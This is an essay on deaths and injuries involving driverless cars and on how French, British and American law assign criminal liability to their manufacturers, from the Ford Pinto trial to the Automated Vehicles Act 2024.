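On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at a reported 98 mph ran into vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed Mikhael Romanenko, aged 27, and his dog. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The authorities detained the Tesla's driver on charges that included vehicular manslaughter, according to the law firm Hastings and Hastings. It is hard to see what the stationary Waymo could have done differently.

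In the early hours of 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of another empty Waymo in Tempe. Waymo told the federal regulator that the car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*). The rider fell into the road, where another car hit them less than a second later and drove away (Boing Boing, 2025). *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, quotes a former Waymo adviser as saying the car was "apparently not at fault". Police later identified a suspect, who faces a hit-and-run charge. But Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, points out that this charge does not explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo.

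The third death was in Dallas on the night of 7 August 2026. Police said a vehicle hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way (FOX 4, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, 2026). He later died in hospital. EV Wire reports that the impact threw him about 30 feet and that the Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side. Both vehicles stopped.

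This crash began much as the Cruise crash did, but if Waymo's account is right, its car detected the man, slowed down and stayed where it was after the impact. The police version is preliminary, and nobody has formally settled who was at fault.

As far as the public American record goes, nobody has yet found an unsupervised driverless car at fault for a death. Herzberg's death doesn't count, because Vasquez was at the wheel, and the woman whom Cruise's car dragged survived. Reyes, a Texas injury lawyer, reviewed the federal file of crashes involving automated driving systems from all companies. The file lists 1,434 crashes from June 2025 to July 2026, 1,200 of them involving a Waymo, and the only death is the one in Tempe.

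This does not establish that the cars were never at fault, because companies write the reports in the file and no court has tried any of the three cases. The file also leaves out other countries, including China, where companies run large driverless fleets. The answer could also change quickly. On 16 November 2026, Phoenix police began investigating a crash that involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

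People still die in crashes with cars that need a supervisor. In October 2026, a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a motorway in Vallejo, California, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026). Tesla has sold that system as one a driver must watch, so the case probably belongs with McGee's.

Less serious crashes show more about how Waymo's cars go wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, over probably more than 100 million miles. Other drivers made serious mistakes in many of them. Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always excessive caution, as when one of its cars stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A stop like that can also kill, because a driver behind may not expect it.

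### Drunk robots

Suppose that Waymo's advantage turns out to hold for deaths as well. Robert Sparrow, who wrote *Killer Robots*, and Mark Howard argued in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) that the moral question would then be about people who still drive. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to sell a driverless car that endangers other people more than human drivers do, just as it would be wrong to put a robot on the road that drove like a drunk.
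2. Once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, the human is the more dangerous driver.
3. If a safer driver is available, putting the more dangerous one on the road is wrong.
4. So people should no longer drive, and the law should stop them.

At that point, Sparrow and Howard say, human drivers will be the moral equivalent of drunk robots. Vikram Bhargava and Brian Berkey make a similar case against human driving once machines drive much more safely than people. On this view, a death caused by the safer machine is no worse than any other road death, and using the machine was a better choice than driving.

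The phrase is harsher than the argument, because Sparrow and Howard are comparing how dangerous drivers are, not their vices. People blame drunk drivers partly because they could have stayed sober, but an ordinary driver who is doing their best has not made their own driving worse. The third step of the argument also depends on the safer driver being available. A nurse who drives to a night shift in rural Texas can't take a Waymo, and a person in Phoenix who can may not be able to afford it twice a day.

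Comparing a machine with the average driver also ignores differences between drivers. If the machine is safer than average only because some drivers are drunk, its safety is a good reason to ban drunk people from driving but little reason to ban anyone else. Waymo's record on serious injuries suggests that drunk driving doesn't explain its whole lead, but there is still too little evidence on deaths to justify banning anyone from driving.

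More basically, the argument can justify having the cars on the road, but not every decision the developer makes about them. A hospital with the lowest death rate in the country can still be to blame for a patient's death if it ignored a broken alarm.

### The people who would have lived

The philosopher Patrick Lin (2013) raised a different problem in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. If driverless cars halved road deaths, some of the people who still died might be people who would have survived if humans had been driving.

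At the 2024 American rate, human drivers would have crashes that kill about 12 people over a billion miles. A fleet at a quarter of that rate would kill three, so nine fewer people would die. But that total fits very different outcomes:

| | The three would have died anyway | The three would have lived |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with human drivers | 12 | 12 |
| Deaths with the fleet | 3 | 3 |
| People who live because of the fleet | 9 | 12 |
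| People who die because of the fleet | 0 | 3 |
| Fewer deaths overall | 9 | 9 |

The truth is probably near the right-hand column. A crash depends on a person and a car reaching the same spot at the same second, and replacing the drivers changes the timing of almost every journey. Machines also make different mistakes. In Waymo's comparison, about 40% of human drivers' injury crashes are collisions at junctions and about 17% are rear-end collisions. For Waymo's cars, about 8% are at junctions and nearly half are rear-end collisions. These figures cover injuries, not deaths, but they make it plausible that a driverless fleet would kill different kinds of people as well as fewer people.

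So the families of the three could truthfully say that their relatives would probably be alive if people had been driving. The twelve who lived instead would never know that driverless cars had saved them, and neither would their families.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer Lin by considering the decision before the cars are on the road, when nobody can know who the three will be. If the fleet cuts everyone's risk from 12 deaths per billion miles to 3, everyone has a reason to prefer it, including the three who will be killed. The families' statement would still be true, but it would not show that anyone had treated their relatives unfairly.

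This reply is convincing as long as everyone's risk falls. Suppose that, of the twelve people human drivers kill, ten are in vehicles and two are on foot, while the three the fleet kills are all on foot. Nine fewer people die, but the risk to pedestrians rises by half, and they could fairly object to facing more danger so that people in cars are safer. A developer therefore needs to check the risk to each group separately, because an average can hide such an increase. Waymo's figures are reassuring, since injuries to pedestrians have fallen more than injuries overall. But some smaller group, such as wheelchair users or children of a certain height, could still face a higher risk than before.

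Airbags are a precedent. In the 1990s, they saved many people but killed some children and short adults who would otherwise have survived their low-speed crashes. The sensible response was to keep airbags but redesign them to inflate less violently. Once carmakers knew whom airbags were killing and how to prevent it, they could not reasonably have defended leaving the design unchanged by saying that airbags saved more people than they killed.

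### Decisions made in advance

A human driver in an emergency has perhaps a second to react, but a developer decides months earlier how its cars will react. Lin has suggested that programming a car in advance to swerve into somebody looks more like premeditated killing than a driver's reflex does. Emmons's question about premeditation, raised earlier about Cruise, comes from the same worry.

Developers decide in advance, so they lose the excuse of panic, but they can also consult experts, run simulations and correct their mistakes before anyone gets hurt, which a driver can't. Planning is worse than reflex only if the plan is bad. Most of the decisions are about how hard to brake, how far to stay from parked cars and how sure the software must be before it acts, so planning for an emergency doesn't amount to choosing victims. Highway engineers make similar decisions when they set a speed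 limit, knowing that some people will die at any limit above walking pace.

Rules fixed in advance can fail in ways that a person on the scene would avoid. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, that stopped on a teenage passenger's foot as he got out. The car stayed there until emergency crews lifted it, and a passer-by heard him screaming for help. Waymo said that he had opened the door while the car was doing 35 mph. After the Cruise crash, staying still when someone is hurt seems an obviously good rule, but almost any human driver would have rolled off the foot. A developer whose sensible rule fails in a case like this is not necessarily at fault, but it would be if it never looked at the case again.

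### Risk for profit, without consent

Pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with driverless cars, which companies operate for profit. Human drivers also endanger people who have not agreed to it, but that risk is roughly mutual because most of those people drive or ride in cars themselves. Someone who never uses a driverless taxi bears some risk from it and gets nothing from the ride.

Pedestrians may still benefit, because they are safer if a Waymo replaces an ordinary taxi. They have also always faced risks from vehicles driven for money, such as lorries, buses and taxis. Few people think that a death caused by a delivery van is worse in itself than one caused by somebody driving to the beach.

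Seeking profit is blameworthy when a company gives up safety for it. Uber removed the second person from its test cars so that it could run more of them, which is a good reason to condemn Uber whether or not a computer was driving. A company that spent its profits on better sensors would not deserve the same criticism.

The objection about consent is harder to answer, because nobody can ask every pedestrian. Elected governments can decide on their behalf, and in California the state grants the permits. But this only works if officials get honest information, so Cruise's false report undermined one of the few ways the public can agree to the risk.

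### The same error in every car

The best-supported of the claimed differences between human and machine driving is that a drunk driver endangers the people near one car, while a flaw in a developer's software is in every car that runs it. That is why Cruise had to recall 950 cars after a single crash.

A faulty update matters less in a small fleet than it might seem. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week. If an update raised their death rate to 24 per billion miles, twice that of human drivers, it would cause about 0.1 deaths a week on average. That is bad, but the company would probably find the fault through minor crashes before anyone died.

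The calculation changes if driverless cars take over all American driving, which is about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or 62 billion a week. Crashes would kill about 740 people a week with human drivers and about 185 with a fleet that had a quarter of their death rate. But if every car received the faulty update, crashes would kill about 1,480 people that week, eight times as many as with the good version. Human error could not cause such an increase, because millions of drivers do not all start making the same mistake at once.

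A developer can reduce the danger of a shared flaw by giving each update to a few cars first, and several competing companies would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Shared software also improves safety because a correction reaches every car, whereas no driver becomes more careful because a stranger has crashed. A death from a shared flaw is no worse for the victim, but the decision that caused it endangered more people than any one driver could. A manager who rushes an update to a million cars takes a bigger risk than a driver who looks down at a phone, and could deserve much more blame, even if only one person happens to die.

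### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. According to Waymo, the child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle, and the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The company said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

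The child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. NTSB investigators report that a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Koopman found no sign that Cruise had done the same. NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash, to examine whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school.

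Waymo's comparison is more demanding than the one in its safety figures, because it uses an imaginary driver who is attentive and sober. If the comparison is accurate, the child's parents can't say that replacing a good driver with a computer made the injury worse, since the computer reacted faster than any person could.

But the comparison begins when the child came into view, and assumes the human driver was also going 17 mph. A careful person who saw a school, a row of parked cars and children on the pavement might already have been driving more slowly. If the car had been going less than about 16 mph and had braked just as hard from the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child. This calculation ignores details such as the child's own movement, but it suggests that driving 2 mph slower might have avoided the collision.

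So the fact that the car reacted better than a human would have doesn't settle whether its speed was reasonable. People would judge a human driver the same way. If a racing driver with superb reflexes went too fast past a school and hit a child at 6 mph, people would say he should have slowed down, and nobody would excuse him just because an ordinary motorist at that speed would have hit the child at 14 mph. Koopman and Widen make the same point about a fleet's overall record.

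This must have some limit, or Waymo would be at fault for every speed above a crawl. A car that passed every parked vehicle at 5 mph would hit almost nobody, but it would block the street and tempt drivers to overtake it near children. The fair standard is what a careful and competent driver would do, which Britain has written into its law on automated vehicles. If such a driver would have passed the school at 17 mph, Waymo did nothing wrong, and its braking spared the child a worse injury. But if that driver would have slowed to 12, the car's speed was a mistake, and whoever chose it had far more time to consider the risk near schools than a driver on the road has.

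## Ford, France and Britain: prosecuting the maker

Suppose that the Waymo in Santa Monica had killed the child, and that managers had already known its cars drove too fast past schools. A prosecutor who wanted to charge the company itself with homicide would find few precedents. The best known is Indiana's case against Ford, which went to trial in 1980 over three deaths in a Pinto. The case did not involve automation, but it raised the question of whether a company can commit homicide through a design decision made years before the crash. France and Britain have since written criminal laws for self-driving cars, and they punish makers for different wrongs.

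### Three deaths in a Pinto

On 10 August 1978, Judy Ulrich, aged 18, was driving a 1973 Ford Pinto near Goshen, Indiana, with her sister Lyn, 16, and her cousin Donna, 18. She had just left a petrol station and had slowed to check the fuel cap when a van ran into the back of the car, according to Fulton County Post's *Landmark 1980 trial against Ford put Winamac in spotlight*. The Pinto burst into flames, and all three died of their burns.

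Ford had put the Pinto's fuel tank far back in the car, where a rear-end collision could damage it. Time's *A charge of company crime* counted more than 50 lawsuits over this design. In June 1978 Ford announced a recall of 1.5 million Pintos to correct it, but the Ulrichs' notice did not arrive until early 1979. A grand jury indicted Ford, but none of its employees, on three counts of reckless homicide, and a judge refused to dismiss the charges. The Christian Science Monitor's *Jury deliberates in Ford Pinto case* called the case the first criminal liability trial against a major corporation.

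The state had to prove that Ford had recklessly caused the deaths. Indiana defines recklessness much as Arizona does, so it was not enough to show that the Pinto was dangerous or that a careful company would have designed it differently.

Judge Harold Staffeldt made the prosecution's task harder. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017), he limited the question of recklessness to whether Ford had pursued the recall too slowly in the 41 days between announcing it and the crash, so the jury was not deciding whether Ford had been reckless to put the fuel tank where it did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reports that Staffeldt conceded in court that he had let in evidence he perhaps should have excluded, which could have led an appeal court to overturn a conviction. He then kept out documents that the prosecutor, Michael Cosentino,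 thought crucial.

Cosentino had $20,000 to present his case, while Ford's budget was rumoured to be $1 million, according to WRTV's *1980*. The court had moved the trial to the small town of Winamac because of publicity, and locals estimated that Ford was paying at least $27,000 a month to rent nine apartments there, according to Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later*. The maximum penalty was $30,000 in fines. Ford spent so heavily because its executives feared that a conviction would expose the company to punitive damages in nearly 40 other Pinto cases, according to Time's *For Ford, for Petersen—and for victory in a Pinto trial*.

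Ford argued that if anyone was criminally liable, it was the van's driver. On 13 March 1980, after 20 hours of deliberation, the jury found the company not guilty. Jurors said that the state had not presented enough evidence of reckless homicide. Some later indicated that they thought Ford had been negligent, but not negligent enough to convict under Indiana's homicide statute. The foreman, Arthur Selmer, said he would not buy a Pinto. Cosentino concluded from the verdict that carmakers "can make any kind of car they want to".

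He overstated the defeat, because the jury had judged only 41 days of Ford's conduct. The jurors' distinction between negligence and recklessness also protects ordinary drivers in much of the United States, so in that respect they treated Ford as they might have treated a person. But the time limit helped Ford in a way it would rarely help a driver, because a carmaker makes most of its choices years before a death.

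*State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002), which draws on interviews with 22 participants, observers and experts, describes the case as having a lasting impact on the law about companies.

### Why companies are hard to convict of homicide

A company has no mind, so a court has to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. English courts used to convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to embody it was personally guilty of the crime. This made large companies the hardest to convict. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter trial of its operator collapsed in 1990 because the prosecution could not show that any single senior person was guilty, although the failures extended high up in the company.

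Parliament replaced this rule in 2007. An organisation now commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management's part in this must be a substantial element of the breach. Prosecutors no longer need to prove that one director was guilty, but they still need evidence about senior management. Phillip Morgan, writing with McDermid and Porter, says that prosecutions remain rare for this reason, and he thinks a case against Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death was probably never viable.

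Causation is another obstacle. Someone else's mistake often comes between a design decision and a death, as the van driver's did in Indiana, and a jury may see that mistake as the real cause. This defence is harder for the maker of a driverless car because the car has no driver to blame, although pedestrians and other motorists can still make mistakes.

Prosecutors may also doubt that a conviction is worth the trouble, because a company can't go to prison and the fines are often small. In June 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its old power lines started a wildfire. The case shows that a company can be guilty of homicide for failing to maintain dangerous equipment, but PG&E paid only about $3.5 million in fines, or roughly $42,000 per death, and prosecutors charged no individual.

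### France: the manufacturer in the driver's place

Under French law, drivers are criminally responsible for the offences they commit while driving. In April 2021 the government used powers that parliament had given it to create an exception for automated cars. The summary in the French Ministry of Ecology's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021) states that when the system is active, "the criminal liability of the vehicle manufacturer or its agent is engaged". Since 1 September 2022, drivers have not been criminally liable for offences that occur while the system controls the car, according to *Analyse et statistiques* (2024) from CCFA, the French carmakers' association.

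French law requires fault, although the ministry's summary makes the manufacturer's liability sound automatic. Article L123-2 of the French highway code (Légifrance, *Code de la route*, 2022) makes the manufacturer "pénalement responsable des délits d'atteinte involontaire à la vie" (criminally responsible for offences of unintentionally causing death). This applies while the automated system controls the car within its conditions of use, and only "lorsqu'il est établi une faute" (when a fault has been established).

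The highway code takes its definition of fault from article 121-3 of the Penal Code. Carelessness, negligence or breach of a legal safety duty can be enough if the accused did not take the normal precautions their role, powers and resources allowed. So ordinary negligence can make a French manufacturer guilty of homicide, whereas Indiana had to prove recklessness. The fault must still be that of someone acting for the company as a governing body or representative, such as a chief executive or a manager with delegated authority.

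The test for convicting individuals is stricter. An engineer or manager who only helped create the conditions for a death is guilty if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they could not have been unaware of. An engineer who overlooked a bug is unlikely to meet this test, but a manager who knew the bug was lethal and shipped the car would probably be guilty.

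The driver keeps some duties. A person in the driver's seat must remain able to take over, and becomes criminally responsible again on taking control, or on failing to do so by the end of the transition period that follows the system's request. Police can read the car's recordings after a crash that causes injury, and the manufacturer must guarantee that the data are intact. This should help with a problem that Cosentino faced, since a prosecutor can at least establish what the car did, but the recordings will not show what the managers knew.

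The French Parliament's *LOI no 2025-622 du 9 juillet 2025 créant l’homicide routier* (2025) reorganised the law on fatal driving. A driver who unintentionally kills someone commits "road homicide" if one of ten aggravating circumstances applies, such as drink, drugs, a hand-held phone or a speed at least 30 km/h over the limit. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000, or ten years and €150,000 if two or more circumstances apply. Article 10 adds road homicide to the offences for which a manufacturer can be held criminally responsible. This was mostly a technical update, because the aggravated forms of the old offence had moved to new articles of the Penal Code.

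Several of the circumstances make little sense for a carmaker, which cannot drink or hold a phone. But an automated car could exceed the speed limit by 30 km/h, and a company could deliberately break a specific safety rule, which is the first circumstance on the list. Each circumstance is worded as something "the driver" did, so a court would have to decide whether a manufacturer can take the driver's place here too.

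No manufacturer seems to have faced prosecution under article L123-2, so nobody knows how strictly French courts will interpret it. They may also have to decide who the manufacturer is. In the Tempe crash, Volvo built the car and Uber installed the software that drove it. Article L123-2 names the vehicle's manufacturer, so it fits a carmaker that designs its own system better than a developer that installs its system in another company's car. Ordinary homicide law would still apply to the developer.

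### Britain: immunity for the person in the car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates the duties of the person in the car from those of the company. Ministers can authorise a car under the Act if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road. This excludes cars like McGee's and Vasquez's, which relied on a human to watch and intervene. The Act creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in position to control an authorised car but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so someone who reads a newspaper while the car runs over a cyclist could not be guilty of causing death by careless driving.

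The immunity covers only the driving, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be guilty of a drink-driving offence. It also ends if the car asks the person to take over and they have not done so by the end of the transition period. It does not protect someone who deliberately tampers with the car to use the system where it is not authorised. A user-in-charge who climbs into the passenger seat keeps a driver's other legal duties until someone else takes over or the system switches off. Wang would therefore have gained no legal protection by doing in an authorised British car what he did in Zhejiang.

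A person who sends out a car in a dangerous condition gets no protection either. If a careful user would have seen the danger when switching the system on, and the car kills someone as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the developer, whose name goes on a public register. This entity has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. A car with nobody in charge must also have a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the journey.

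Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at improving road safety overall. In June 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) described a draft with five themes, including anticipating hazards. If ministers adopt the draft, a car's speed past a school will matter as well as its braking.

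Under the Act, an authorised car also commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence if a person had been in control, assuming that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. Koopman and Widen's computer driver works in a similar way, but their proposal makes the manufacturer pay the victim, while the British Act lets ministers fine the company, order it to put things right or compensate road users, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The fines could depend on the company's turnover. Ministers can impose these sanctions without showing that anyone at the company was at fault, and the sanctions are not criminal convictions. Singh and Singh describe a 2018 Act under which the car's insurer pays for harm the car causes while driving itself, so compensation does not depend on a minister's order.

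### False and missing safety information

The main criminal offences the Act creates for companies concern what they tell the government. A company commits an offence if it gives ministers false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its cars, or fails to provide safety information that it has a duty to provide. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive. The company's only defence is to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both.

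The offence is graver if someone dies or suffers a serious injury. Prosecutors then have to show several things:

1. The company gave false information or left out information that it had to provide.
2. Accurate information would have disclosed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident.
3. One of the cars had an incident of that kind while driving itself.
4. The incident killed or seriously injured someone.

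The maximum rises to 14 years. A company can defend itself by proving that its earlier offence no longer significantly affected the risk by the time of the crash, perhaps because it had corrected the software.

The prison terms are for individuals. The government can require a company to nominate someone who agrees to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits the basic offence, the nominated person commits it too, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to or connives in the offence is also guilty. Both appear to be liable to the aggravated charge after a death, because the Act treats them as having committed the basic offence themselves.

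These rules address a problem exposed by the Uber case, that knowledge can be scattered across a company. A company that never put together what its employees knew has to prove that it took every reasonable precaution, and one with no dedicated safety manager would struggle to do that. However, a manager who never intended to conceal anything could face a long sentence for poor record-keeping, so the due diligence defence is very important.

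### Why the company is not the criminal driver

Ministers base this scheme on the work of the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms. TaxiPoint quotes Lightwood, the transport minister, as saying the Act follows their recommendation to make new legal entities liable when a car drives itself. The entities and their senior managers would also have a "duty of candour" towards the government.

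The Law Commissions, which reported in January 2022, preferred regulatory penalties for bad driving, although it would have been simpler to declare the company the driver and keep the existing offences. They wanted companies and regulators to learn from mistakes without first looking for someone to blame. A company that expects prosecution after every fatal error has a reason to say as little as possible, as Cruise did after its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

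Driving offences are also poorly suited to companies. If the company counted as the driver, a single careless manoeuvre by one of its cars could make the company guilty of causing death by careless driving, even if everyone who built the car had taken great care.

France handles this problem differently, by putting the manufacturer in the driver's place but requiring proof of the manufacturer's own fault. A bereaved family in Britain might reasonably prefer that, because a British company that was honest but careless may face a financial penalty and no trial, so no criminal court will have found it at fault for the death. Corporate manslaughter remains possible, but only for a gross breach.

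### What is in force

Most of this had still not taken effect in December 2026. The provisions on authorisation, the company's responsibilities, safety information and the immunity of the person in the car had not come into force by mid-June. Under the Act, ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved the safety principles, which Lightwood expects to present in 2027. So nobody in Britain can yet be a user-in-charge, and no company can yet commit the new offences about safety information.

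Smaller parts have taken effect. Since January 2026, tampering with a car's software has counted as tampering with the car. Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. From 7 January 2027, regulations will restrict certain marketing terms to authorised cars, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains. A British driver in McGee's position should then hear fewer claims that a supervised car drives itself.

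The new permits are not yet in use in London. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that the cars the British company Wayve supplies for Uber have ordinary private-hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that companies hoped to start driverless services within months. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's roads.

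### Who counts as the driver in American states

Singh and Singh describe the American rules as a loose network of state laws. Many of these laws name a stand-in for the driver, mainly so that traffic rules still apply to someone. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator when the system is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car, but only for judging compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. Police can therefore enforce a red light against the company, but the rule was not written to make the company guilty of homicide if the car runs the light and kills someone.

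California treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. This left police unsure what to do when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, since there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The notice is not a fine, but the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permits, can act on it.

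IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes a new law, SB 1246, that allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. From 2028, companies will also need remote drivers and local staff who can deal with stranded cars. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that as many as five Waymos blocked emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin, Texas, and concludes that driverless cars and human drivers operate in "two different legal realities". These rules deal with tickets and traffic jams, and a death would still fall under the general law of homicide.

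### One known defect under three sets of rules

Suppose a company's test records show that its driverless taxis sometimes fail to detect pedestrians in heavy rain. A senior manager reads and understands the records, but postpones the repair for two months so that the company can open in another city on time. The company does not tell the regulator, although it has a duty to. One wet evening a taxi runs over and kills a man who is crossing with the lights. Assume the company both built the system and counts as the car's manufacturer, and that the British Act is fully in force.

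| | France | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charge against the company | Unintentional homicide | Withholding safety information, aggravated by a death | Involuntary manslaughter |
| What the charge punishes | Carelessness that caused the death | Hiding the danger from the government | Criminal negligence that caused the death |
| Maximum for the company | Fine of €375,000, or €500,000 or more for road homicide | Unlimited fine | Fine |
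| Maximum for the manager | Five years, or seven or more for road homicide | 14 years | Four years |
| Other possible action | Suspension of the car's approval | Corporate manslaughter charge; loss of authorisation | Loss of permits; federal charges over false records |

In France, the manager's decision would put the company at fault, provided that he had the authority to act for it. He could also be personally guilty, because he knew of a grave risk and let it continue. Prosecutors would not have to show that the company hid anything. They might charge road homicide if postponing the repair deliberately broke a specific safety rule. Companies face up to five times the fine for an individual, but even the higher French fine would be small for a large developer.

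British prosecutors would have a strong case without having to prove that the decision to postpone was grossly careless. Honest reporting would have shown a higher risk of hitting pedestrians in the rain, and a taxi then hit a pedestrian in the rain. The manager would be guilty if he consented to or connived in the failure to report that risk. But the charge would cover only his deception of the regulator, not his decision to send cars out in weather in which he knew they could not detect people.

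The Californian case would look most like Indiana's. Vehicular manslaughter would be hard to apply without a human driver, so prosecutors would have to use the general law and prove criminal negligence. The known defect would make negligence much easier to prove than it was with Ford. PG&E's guilty plea shows that such a charge against a company can succeed, although a plea does not show how a jury would decide. California could also withdraw the company's permits, as it did with Cruise, and the man's family could ask a civil jury for punitive damages, as the plaintiffs did in the Tesla case. Either could cost the company far more than the criminal fine.

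Suppose that the manager had told the regulator everything, and the regulator had let the taxis keep running while the company worked on a repair. The British information offences would no longer apply, leaving corporate manslaughter for the company and gross negligence manslaughter for the manager, both much harder to prove. In France, the carelessness would remain, though the company would cite the regulator's decision as evidence that it had behaved reasonably. This seems roughly right. Telling the regulator makes the manager less to blame, because he has let someone with the power to stop him judge the risk. It doesn't fully excuse him, since he still knew more about the defect than the regulator did and could have kept the taxis off the road when it rained.

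If a junior engineer were the only person who had read the test report, French prosecutors might have trouble attributing the engineer's fault to the company, unless they could show that its representatives were careless in letting the report go unread by anyone more senior. British prosecutors would need only to show that required information was never provided, and the company would then have to explain why its precautions had failed. A conviction would be hardest to get in California, because nobody senior knew of the danger and the engineer had no power to stop the cars.

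Parliament also ranked these wrongs through the sentences it set. Someone who sends a driverless car onto the road without authorisation or licensed oversight, and so kills a person, faces up to life imprisonment. The absent-driver analogy fits that offence almost exactly. If a company instead obtains authorisation by lying about a lethal defect, its cars remain authorised until a minister withdraws the authorisation. When one of those cars kills somebody, the managers responsible for the lie face at most 14 years under the Act, even though they knew about the danger and hid it from the one body that could have stopped them.
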